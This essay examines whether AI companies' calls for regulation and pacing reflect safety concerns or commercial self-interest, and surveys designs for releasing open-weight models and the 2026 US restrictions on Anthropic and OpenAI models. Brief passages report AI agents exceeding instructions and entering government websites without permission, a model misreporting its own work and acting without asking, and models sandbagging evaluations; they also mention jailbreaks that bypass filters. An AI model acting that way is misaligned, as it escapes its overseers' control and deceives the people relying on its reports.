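The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

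Governments can compel people in ways that no company can. Stigler wrote that industries try to use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products and fix prices. Established companies often prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. These companies tend to win because a few producers can organise more easily than millions of consumers, who are often poorly informed (ProMarket, 2021).

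Stigler tested the idea on American trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds if a truck served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in a state's average rail journey, as one would expect if railways lobbied hardest where trucks threatened them most. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, which fits the public aim of protecting roads. The limits seem to have served both the railways and the public.

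A company can even gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, describe this as a way to drive competitors out of a market. Suppose a large company sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $8 on each, for a profit of $200. A new rule adds 50 cents to its cost per unit and $2 to the costs of smaller competitors. Some of them close, and the price rises to $11. If the large company still sells 100 units, its profit grows to $250. If the price had risen by only 25 cents, its profit would have fallen to $175. With sales unchanged, the company gains only if the price rises by more than its cost per unit does.

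Pacing would help Anthropic in this way only if the rules burdened its competitors more than they burdened Anthropic, and applied to the competitors that matter. Customers would then have to pay more for Anthropic's models or switch to them. Requiring embedded evaluators could meet the first condition, since Anthropic already has them. A speed limit is less promising for Anthropic, because it restrains the leader first and Anthropic's customers pay for a model that is ahead. Chinese developers could catch up if the limit did not bind them.

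Pacing could also benefit the leading companies much as a cartel would. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less on the race and keep its place in it. Such coordination therefore raises questions of antitrust law, which AI companies have been discussing in Washington, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

### The accusations from American critics

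David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made the charge of regulatory capture most persistently. Fortune (2026) reports his view that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point".

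Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprint of a Fortune newsletter. Sacks replied that Amodei himself had not denied it. The story is weak evidence because no named witness or recording supports it.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, relies on public facts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. It has had two profitable quarters in a row, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf believes Amodei is genuinely concerned but "not worried enough to delay going public," and thinks the concern comes second to his commercial ambitions.

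Karpf also thinks every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and he expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who did similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one of those jobs, he argues, and evaluators on similar pay would depend on people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

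Sacks fears that Anthropic's rules would be too strict, while Karpf fears they would be too weak. Both could be right only if the rules were easy for Anthropic and hard for others. Karpf exaggerates, however, when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay had already called for governments to require embedded evaluators, and the November essay outlined a law.

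Other critics point to the July letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first to sign it, on a Friday. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX followed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a software company that had signed, publicly criticised Anthropic's stance. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Amodei then defended it.

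Anthropic's refusal is poor evidence of a commercial motive, because OpenAI and Google had the same motive but signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that all three companies still depend on selling access to closed models. Signing had almost no downside for OpenAI and Google, while refusing brought Anthropic several days of bad publicity. A company that cared only about its business might have signed and lobbied quietly for the rules it wanted.

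Constantin has a better argument that Anthropic is inconsistent. Six weeks earlier, when the government's order took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic itself objected to a restriction on access to AI. Amodei could answer that he wants an agreed test for every capable model, not an abrupt order aimed at one company. But the episode suggests that Anthropic, like other companies, sees the drawbacks of a restriction more clearly when the restriction applies to it.

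### The accusations from China

Two Chinese state newspapers make a similar case. A column in China Daily, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), argues that Amodei describes a threat to Anthropic's business as a threat to national security. It cites OpenRouter figures suggesting that Chinese models account for more than half of the tokens American companies use on that platform.

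These figures show that Anthropic has strong competition, which makes a commercial motive plausible but does not prove it. The column is weaker on distillation. It says Washington has published no evidence that Chinese companies illegally extracted the weights or data of American models, but the main accusation is that they collected the models' answers.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Chinese experts on Amodei's September essay. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, thinks Amodei wants to limit Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argues that if people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather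 than an ordinary business, which raises its valuation. Liu also warns that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, finds the essay contradictory because Amodei asks for China's cooperation on pacing while seeking to hold China back. Amodei wrote that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He says openly that he wants the United States to stay ahead, so Chinese readers can object to this aim without suspecting a hidden commercial motive.

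A newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think in general. Views from elsewhere are more mixed. The guidelines that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI treat as real some of the dangers Amodei describes, even though Z.ai's business depends on open models. The Shanghai business news service Yicai relayed doubts about OpenAI. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("OpenAI slams on the brakes and suspends frontier training for two weeks"), quoted internet users who wondered whether "we paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

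### Amodei's replies

Amodei had already addressed the charge of protectionism in July. He wrote in Anthropic's statement on open weights that banning them would protect American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He said he had not signed the letter because he doubted its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from common materials, while a defence would take years.

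On 15 August, after Baker's remarks, Amodei gave a longer answer on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with little revenue or low spending on training. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but blamed scaling laws, the tendency of models to improve as developers put more resources into them. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thinks open-weight models mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He also supports a body like FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

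The exemptions are a reasonable answer to Sacks, but they don't rule out self-interest. Stigler noted that small companies often get favourable terms in regulated industries because they have political influence too. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8%. A large company may therefore have to accept exemptions for start-ups to get a law passed that restrains the few competitors it worries about. Karpf's objection also applies to a FINRA-like body, since the industry would help to run it.

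In his September essay, Amodei mentioned the charge of regulatory capture only in passing, as something Anthropic had put up with for supporting regulation. His main response was to commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators before anyone else had agreed to them. In November, he added that the company had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true only some of the time, and that the company sometimes had little choice.

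### What each motive predicts

If concern for safety and commercial interest would lead a company to do the same thing, its conduct cannot show which one motivated it. The useful evidence comes from cases where the two would lead it to act differently.

| Evidence | Expected if safety comes first | Expected if business comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The company accepts some that its competitors avoid | The company accepts only cheap or shared ones |
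| Timing | Warnings come before the competition becomes serious | Warnings start or grow when competitors catch up |
| Other people's views | People with nothing to gain share the concern | Support comes mainly from people who would profit |
| Content of proposals | Duties fall on the company itself, with few extra benefits | Proposals include protection from competitors or lawsuits |

### Costs the companies accepted alone

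OpenAI has made the most visible sacrifices. In August it stopped part of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about a fifth as much compute as the model activity being monitored. In late September it paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

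On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, that the model could complete more work by itself than earlier ones, but was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

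OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop the model. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and one that uses outside services without permission could get OpenAI sued. The timing was also convenient, since the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

The training pauses are harder to explain as ordinary quality control, because the models OpenAI delayed were not yet ready to sell. Outsiders cannot rule out the explanation in Yicai's report that a training run was going badly. But after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had a documented reason to pause. AISI, which sells no models, had also reported in August that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test.

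OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is more ambiguous. According to Mok, Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. But Yicai reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's results. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue had passed $11.5 billion. OpenAI might have wanted to wait even without the safety work.

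Anthropic has accepted smaller sacrifices. Its evaluators and its 14-day wait before using a new model for research have been a small burden so far. Postponing the training of its next model by six weeks is a bigger sacrifice, though it does not interrupt sales of current models. The company has ruled out a longer unilateral pause. Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay quotes Anthropic's argument that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that it thinks is missing.

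This refusal is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Someone who wants to preserve fish stocks may support a catch limit for every boat but refuse to stop fishing while the others continue. But a company that wants to keep its lead would make the same argument.

Anthropic's warnings about AI may have hurt the company. A Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) found that five in every thousand words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate. Critics think this helped bring about the June order that took the company's best models offline. If the warnings were a sales technique, they may have backfired badly, yet Anthropic kept making them, which could suggest that it meant them. It may also have judged that they still attracted more customers and investors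 than they drove away.

### What Anthropic said before Kimi K3

Amodei's concern about AI long predates the Chinese challenge. He was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and argued for regulation in US Senate testimony in July 2023, a year and a half before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Anthropic was also a small challenger to Google and OpenAI in 2023, and companies in that position usually gain little from heavier rules.

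In January 2026, six months before Kimi K3, Amodei called for a law requiring every frontier company to disclose its safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

Amodei's support for slowing down, however, is new. He dismissed a pause in 2023 and endorsed pacing in September 2026, two months after Moonshot AI launched K3. The launch came on 16 July, the same day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the dates cannot show whether the competitor or the incident he cites changed his mind. They do count against the idea that he invented his fears to deal with Chinese competition.

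### People with less to gain

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total before resigning in September. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they express more fear in private than in the press. He denied that this was a "marketing stunt". He also quit publicly and called the company irresponsible, which suggests that he wasn't trying to help Anthropic's share sale.

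His testimony is evidence that the fear is sincere but not that the response is adequate, since he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best. As an employee he has an interest in saying so, but he also admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which reflects badly on it.

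The employees who signed the July letter on pacing are in a similar position. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, another AI company (Willison, 2026). Many of them probably own shares in their employers, and a slowdown could lower the value of those shares by hurting the company or raise it by protecting the company. Karpf, who has no such shares, accepts that Amodei is sincere but still rejects his plan.

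### Advantages that safety does not require

Companies that use regulation to protect themselves usually also want protection from lawsuits and from stricter local laws. Amodei opposes both a legal safe harbor and broad federal preemption. These positions could cost Anthropic a great deal of money if its models caused serious harm, so they are probably the best evidence in his proposals against the charge of regulatory capture.

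Amodei's demands concerning China suggest self-interest, since tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation would weaken Anthropic's competitors, whatever else they achieved. He defends these measures mainly by arguing that an authoritarian government could use superior AI for military dominance or repression. He adds that they would hamper dangerous models that American law cannot reach. Someone could share his fear of runaway AI without accepting the first argument, and a reader in Beijing almost certainly would reject it. The measures are not necessary for testing or embedded evaluators, but they matter to a plan that would slow American companies while preserving the American lead.

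The proposal for embedded evaluators is somewhere in between. Karpf objects that Amodei wants to make competitors do what Anthropic already does, so the law would cost Anthropic very little extra. But that would be true of any company that adopted a good practice early. The proposal would be less open to suspicion if the government chose and paid the evaluators, and if Anthropic could not withdraw their powers.

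### Lobbying and political money

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the US government. Issue One, a political reform group, compiled the figures for April to June 2026. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, published Issue One's figures for the previous quarter.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million |
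| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The issues it lobbied on included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. This mix matches its public position, which combines measures against China with safety rules. The amounts alone don't show whether a company wanted more regulation or less.

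Lobbying spending rose again in the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million from July to September, 23% more than in the previous quarter. This implies about $6.1 million for the earlier quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million, so the two organisations must be counting differently. By either count, the companies spend heavily on lobbying over policy that affects them.

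Anthropic donated $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post report by Earle (2026). That is about 11 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Leading the Future, a fund with links to OpenAI, helped defeat Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary, where groups close to Anthropic had supported him.

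Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, who says a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". The donations are consistent with that motive, but they would be just as useful to a company that wanted regulation for safety. They contradict Brendan Steinhauser, the head of a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, who told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Before Altman endorsed pacing in September, a fund linked to OpenAI had worked against a candidate who wanted stricter rules, which makes OpenAI's position look less clear than Anthropic's.

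### The interests of those who oppose restrictions

Nvidia, which led the July letter, sells the chips needed to run any large model. Stigler observed that producers try to hold back substitutes for their product and encourage the products people buy with it. Butter makers, for instance, would like less margarine and more bread. Cheap open-weight models help Nvidia in the same way that bread helps butter makers, since every company that runs its own copy needs chips. Nvidia also loses customers in China to export controls, and a slower race could reduce its orders from American developers.

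Other signatories stand to gain too. Microsoft rents out computers that customers use to run open-weight models. Palantir sells software that uses other companies' models, so cheaper models help its business. According to China Daily, nearly 200 start-ups told the White House that restricting access to Chinese open models would cripple hundreds of American AI businesses. The start-ups are probably the best judges of what restrictions would cost them, but they have little reason to dwell on what an attacker could do with the same models.

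The opponents do no better than Anthropic on the same tests. None of them gave anything up by signing the letter. According to Axios, Kimi K3 prompted it while the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. The signatories were therefore responding to an immediate threat to their business. But Meta and Hugging Face had supported open models for years before K3, just as Amodei had supported regulation. People with no company to protect also agree with them, including university researchers who need the weights to study how models work.

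Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the podcast with Sacks, accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open source and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Palihapitiya, Sacks and Baker are all investors, who can profit from companies that compete with Anthropic or build on cheaper models. They could still be right about the concentration of power, which Amodei concedes is a real tendency, but their motives are not clearly more trustworthy than his.

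### Why mixed motives do not settle the argument

A rule can protect the public and large companies at once. The Conversable Economist (2022) summarises how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's theory along these lines. American law requires drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective. Large companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones can, but few people would conclude that nobody should test medicines. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but they also led many small banks to leave the market.

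Anthropic's motives are especially hard to separate because Amodei thinks his "race to the top" works best when Anthropic is ahead. Someone who sincerely believes this can describe almost any profitable decision as good for safety. The belief may be correct, but it means that ordinary business success can't show whether the company is motivated by safety or self-interest.

An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. Amodei's claim that nobody can recall published weights is true whatever he hopes to gain from it. A company that points out a real and dangerous flaw in a competitor's model may well want that competitor's customers.

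Motives matter more when outsiders have to rely on a company's word. Amodei says AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer, and the best evidence for this is inside Anthropic and its competitors. Investors who believe him may pay more for Anthropic's shares. Evaluators with access to that evidence could check the claim, provided that Anthropic could not dismiss them for reporting that the claim was wrong.

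## Proposals to keep the frontier closed and let open models follow

Under one possible compromise, companies would keep the most capable models closed and under supervision, and developers could publish the weights of less capable ones. As the frontier advanced and once-leading models became ordinary, developers could release open-weight models of the same standard. The delay would give defenders some time to prepare for how attackers might use them. This compromise would not require anyone to settle what the developers' motives are.

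The market already roughly fits this proposal, with the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed one. OpenAI has also followed this approach deliberately. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the closed frontier models, including its own GPT-5, which launched two days later.

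Several people have proposed versions of this split as a general policy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for clear thresholds for open release, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. Amodei's position is similar, but in the July statement published by Anthropic he wanted tests to establish whether open models are riskier, rather than have this "decided in advance". Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the split. "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models," he wrote in a post quoted by PPC Land.

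A government could write the split into law in at least four ways:

| Design | Who decides | What they measure | What happens to a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The developer, or a regulator if testing is mandatory | Dangerous abilities, including after someone removes the safeguards | It stays closed, or the developer removes the dangerous abilities |
| Fixed lag | Lawmakers set the wait, and an official or evaluator applies it | Time since a closed model reached the same level | It waits until the time is up |
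| Gated access | The developer or the government | Who the customer is and what they want the model for | Only approved customers can use it |
| Safe harbor | Lawmakers set the terms, and independent evaluators apply them | The risk of publishing the weights | It stays closed until it passes |

### Release below a capability threshold

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, decided that two of its models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, were safe to publish. The company tested the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and their ability to use it. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tried to get dangerous help out of Inkling, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines then retrained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker might.

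The retrained versions were about as capable of dangerous work as existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This was a relative threshold, because Thinking Machines asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. An absolute threshold would depend only on whether the model could do serious harm, and more models would exceed it every year as they improved. Models might never exceed a relative threshold if developers moved in small steps. If a rule let each new model add up to 5% to what attackers can do, ten releases that each added the full 5% would let attackers do 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as much as before, although every model complied. Chinese developers would also help to set the standard, since each stronger model they published would allow American companies to publish one just as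 strong.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with the closed frontier is even more lenient, because filters and account checks limit the help an attacker can get from GPT-5. A downloadable model could be well behind GPT-5 and still be the most useful one available to a criminal. OpenAI also tested retrained versions of gpt-oss, but a law that relied only on the comparison could allow dangerous models to be released.

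A model judged too dangerous to publish can still be useful to the public. Thinking Machines suggests giving a small group access first, then offering everyone a monitored service, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, a company can also offer a monitored fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines sells one, Tinker, so it would gain from a rule that encouraged this. It also points out that a model too dangerous to publish today may become less dangerous as defences improve.

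Developers could game a threshold by making little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, which the tests might then miss, or by training the model to do badly on the test questions. Independent testers who kept their questions secret would make both tricks harder. But no test can rule out that someone will later make the model more dangerous by writing better software for running it as an agent, and by then the developer could not withdraw it.

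Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or stopping it. Its decision about Inkling was relatively easy because stronger models were already available to download. It has not yet applied the method to a model that would be the strongest of its kind.

### Release after a fixed lag

A simpler law would let developers publish a model a set time after a closed model reached the same level. None of the main parties to the dispute has proposed this.

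The wait would give defenders time to use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses. Thinking Machines makes a similar argument for giving defenders early access, which it compares to responsible disclosure in software. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, so the vendor can fix it before the public hears about it. This works for problems that people can fix quickly. A software company may be able to patch a browser within weeks, but Amodei thinks defences against an engineered virus would take years. A fixed lag could therefore end before those defences were ready.

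Someone would also have to decide when two models were equally capable. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found open models between 5 and 22 months behind, depending on the task. A model could therefore be a year behind in general ability but almost match the frontier at a specific skill, such as writing exploits. A law based on average scores could allow a model's release before defenders had dealt with its most dangerous skill, while one that required a separate test for every skill could delay the whole model because of one strong result.

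Closed developers could manipulate the starting date of the delay for open models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 but did not release a model of that class to the public until June. If the delay began at public release, a company could hold up its open competitors by keeping its own best model restricted for longer. If it began when the company first used the model internally, outsiders would have to learn the date from the company or an embedded evaluator. Open developers could also cheat by making a model score badly so that it appeared to match an older one.

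A fixed lag has a bigger problem if only one country adopts it. Suppose that Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by three months, and that American ones must wait twelve:

American open models' lag behind Chinese ones = 12 − 3 = 9 months

Actual releases give a similar result. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. On 4 November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored at least as well on Raschka's index. Under a twelve-month rule, an American company with an equally good model could not publish its weights until 1 September 2027, almost ten months after Moonshot. Amazon would have had to wait until June 2027 to publish Ergo, which it has already released.

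The last nine months of that wait would do little for safety, because an attacker could download the Chinese model. Lawmakers could add an exception that let American companies publish once an equally capable foreign model was available. This would remove the nine-month disadvantage, but Moonshot or another Chinese company would decide when American models came out. A long lag makes much more sense as part of an agreement that China has also signed.

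### Access for approved users

Anthropic already uses gated access for its strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company initially thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wide release of Mythos. Less than three months later, it launched Fable 5 for everyone, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It kept this arrangement in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

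Bove explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but stronger filters. Approved customers therefore get fewer restrictions on the same capabilities. The system depends on the filters, because anyone who bypasses them with a jailbreak gets some of what Anthropic meant to reserve for its partners.

People could also get around the approval process by using a false identity, an account shared by an employee of an approved company, or a stolen account. Approved customers could collect the model's answers for distillation. The developer can watch for such abuse and close accounts, which is the main advantage of gated access over publishing weights.

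A company or government that chooses which customers get early access to a model has considerable power. A bank with early access can fix its systems before its competitors know about the flaws in theirs, and a software company can start building products sooner. A developer might favour its biggest customers, and officials might favour companies on good terms with the government. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of favouritism, but they would slow approvals in a field where a few weeks matter.

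Transformer suggests that developers might also give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users. This would help a hospital or laboratory that cannot send its data to an outside company. But the restriction would last only until a user leaked the weights, by accident or on purpose.

Safety researchers especially need access to weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could examine open weights directly. It would give vetted researchers that kind of access to models the public cannot download. *Position* (2025) instead proposes requiring frontier companies to publish small "analog" versions of their closed models. Anyone could then study the analogs while the full models stayed closed. The paper cites research in which safety methods developed on small models also worked on frontier ones.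 But researchers cannot study a dangerous skill in a small model that lacks it, and the most worrying skills tend to appear first in the largest models.

### A safe harbor in return for open releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that Congress protect the leading AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

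This safe harbor would protect companies from lawsuits over working together, whereas the one Amodei opposes would protect them from lawsuits over harm their models cause. A different safe harbor could shield an open-weight developer from liability for what other people do with its model, provided the developer had tested modified versions first.

The schedule matters because American open releases have so far been voluntary and irregular. Someone who builds a product on an American open-weight model cannot know whether a better one will come out next year. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading companies do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

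According to Just Security, worries about antitrust law might lead the companies to accept such a deal. Employees of leading developers often say in private that their own lawyers' worries are a central reason they do not cooperate more. Legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

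*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Lawyers' caution shows that the law is unclear, but not that it forbids companies to share information about security threats. If the two agencies could clarify the law with new guidelines, Congress would not need to grant an exemption, and the Manhattan Institute's proposal would lose its bargaining chip. The institute's case is stronger for cooperation that might actually break the law, such as an agreement to slow down.

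The trade might also lead a company that fears distillation to want its model to fail the safety tests, because it could then keep the model closed and still claim to have offered it. To remove that incentive, Congress could suspend the antitrust protection until a model passed. But companies would then press the evaluators to approve models that ought to fail, and the public would lose the benefits of security cooperation just when a dangerous model had appeared.

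A company could also meet the schedule by publishing models that nobody wanted, so the law would need to define "capable", perhaps by requiring each open model to match what the same company had sold a certain number of months earlier. That would bring back the problems of a fixed lag, including choosing which tests to use. If the required lag were much longer than three months, equally good Chinese models would also come out before the American ones.

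### What happened when Washington restricted releases

The US government tried parts of these designs in the summer of 2026, though it restricted only closed models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was to be voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days later, the government imposed a mandatory restriction.

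Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Axios report summarised in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. The company had already completed pre-release testing with the government. At 5:21 p.m. it received a formal export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

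The order left American customers free to use the models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to the company, hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 at the time. Gated access would need an identity system in place before an emergency, and checking every user's nationality would greatly reduce users' privacy.

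The government's letter did not explain the danger, so it is hard to judge whether the model deserved to fail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said this mainly involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that in a demonstration the model found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked across a broad range of tasks. Anthropic had good reason to play down the problem, but the government did not set out its case in writing.

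Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Instead, it had to negotiate. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Bove puts the number of partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Users the government trusted therefore regained access to the model with fewer filters before the public regained access to the more heavily guarded one.

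The government lifted the controls on 30 June, dropping the licence requirement in exchange for security commitments, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test future models before release and to assign research staff to work on the government's concerns. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale could help officials distinguish a minor flaw from one that justifies withdrawing a model. On 12 June, nobody had an agreed way to do this.

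OpenAI faced a milder restriction. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and customers needed government clearance first, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported.

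No one announced that the request had legal force, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut off a competitor's models. Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. OpenAI said a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release a model, and complained that the government had not yet finished its standards. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration had lifted the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

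In August, the White House discussed a more regular procedure with the companies, in which developers would voluntarily give CAISI access to a new model for 30 days before release to evaluate its cybersecurity risks. Forkast reports that the framework covers closed frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and that open-weight developers face no such review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reports that the guidelines exempt American open-weight models. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders could not check what counted as a failure or what would happen after one.

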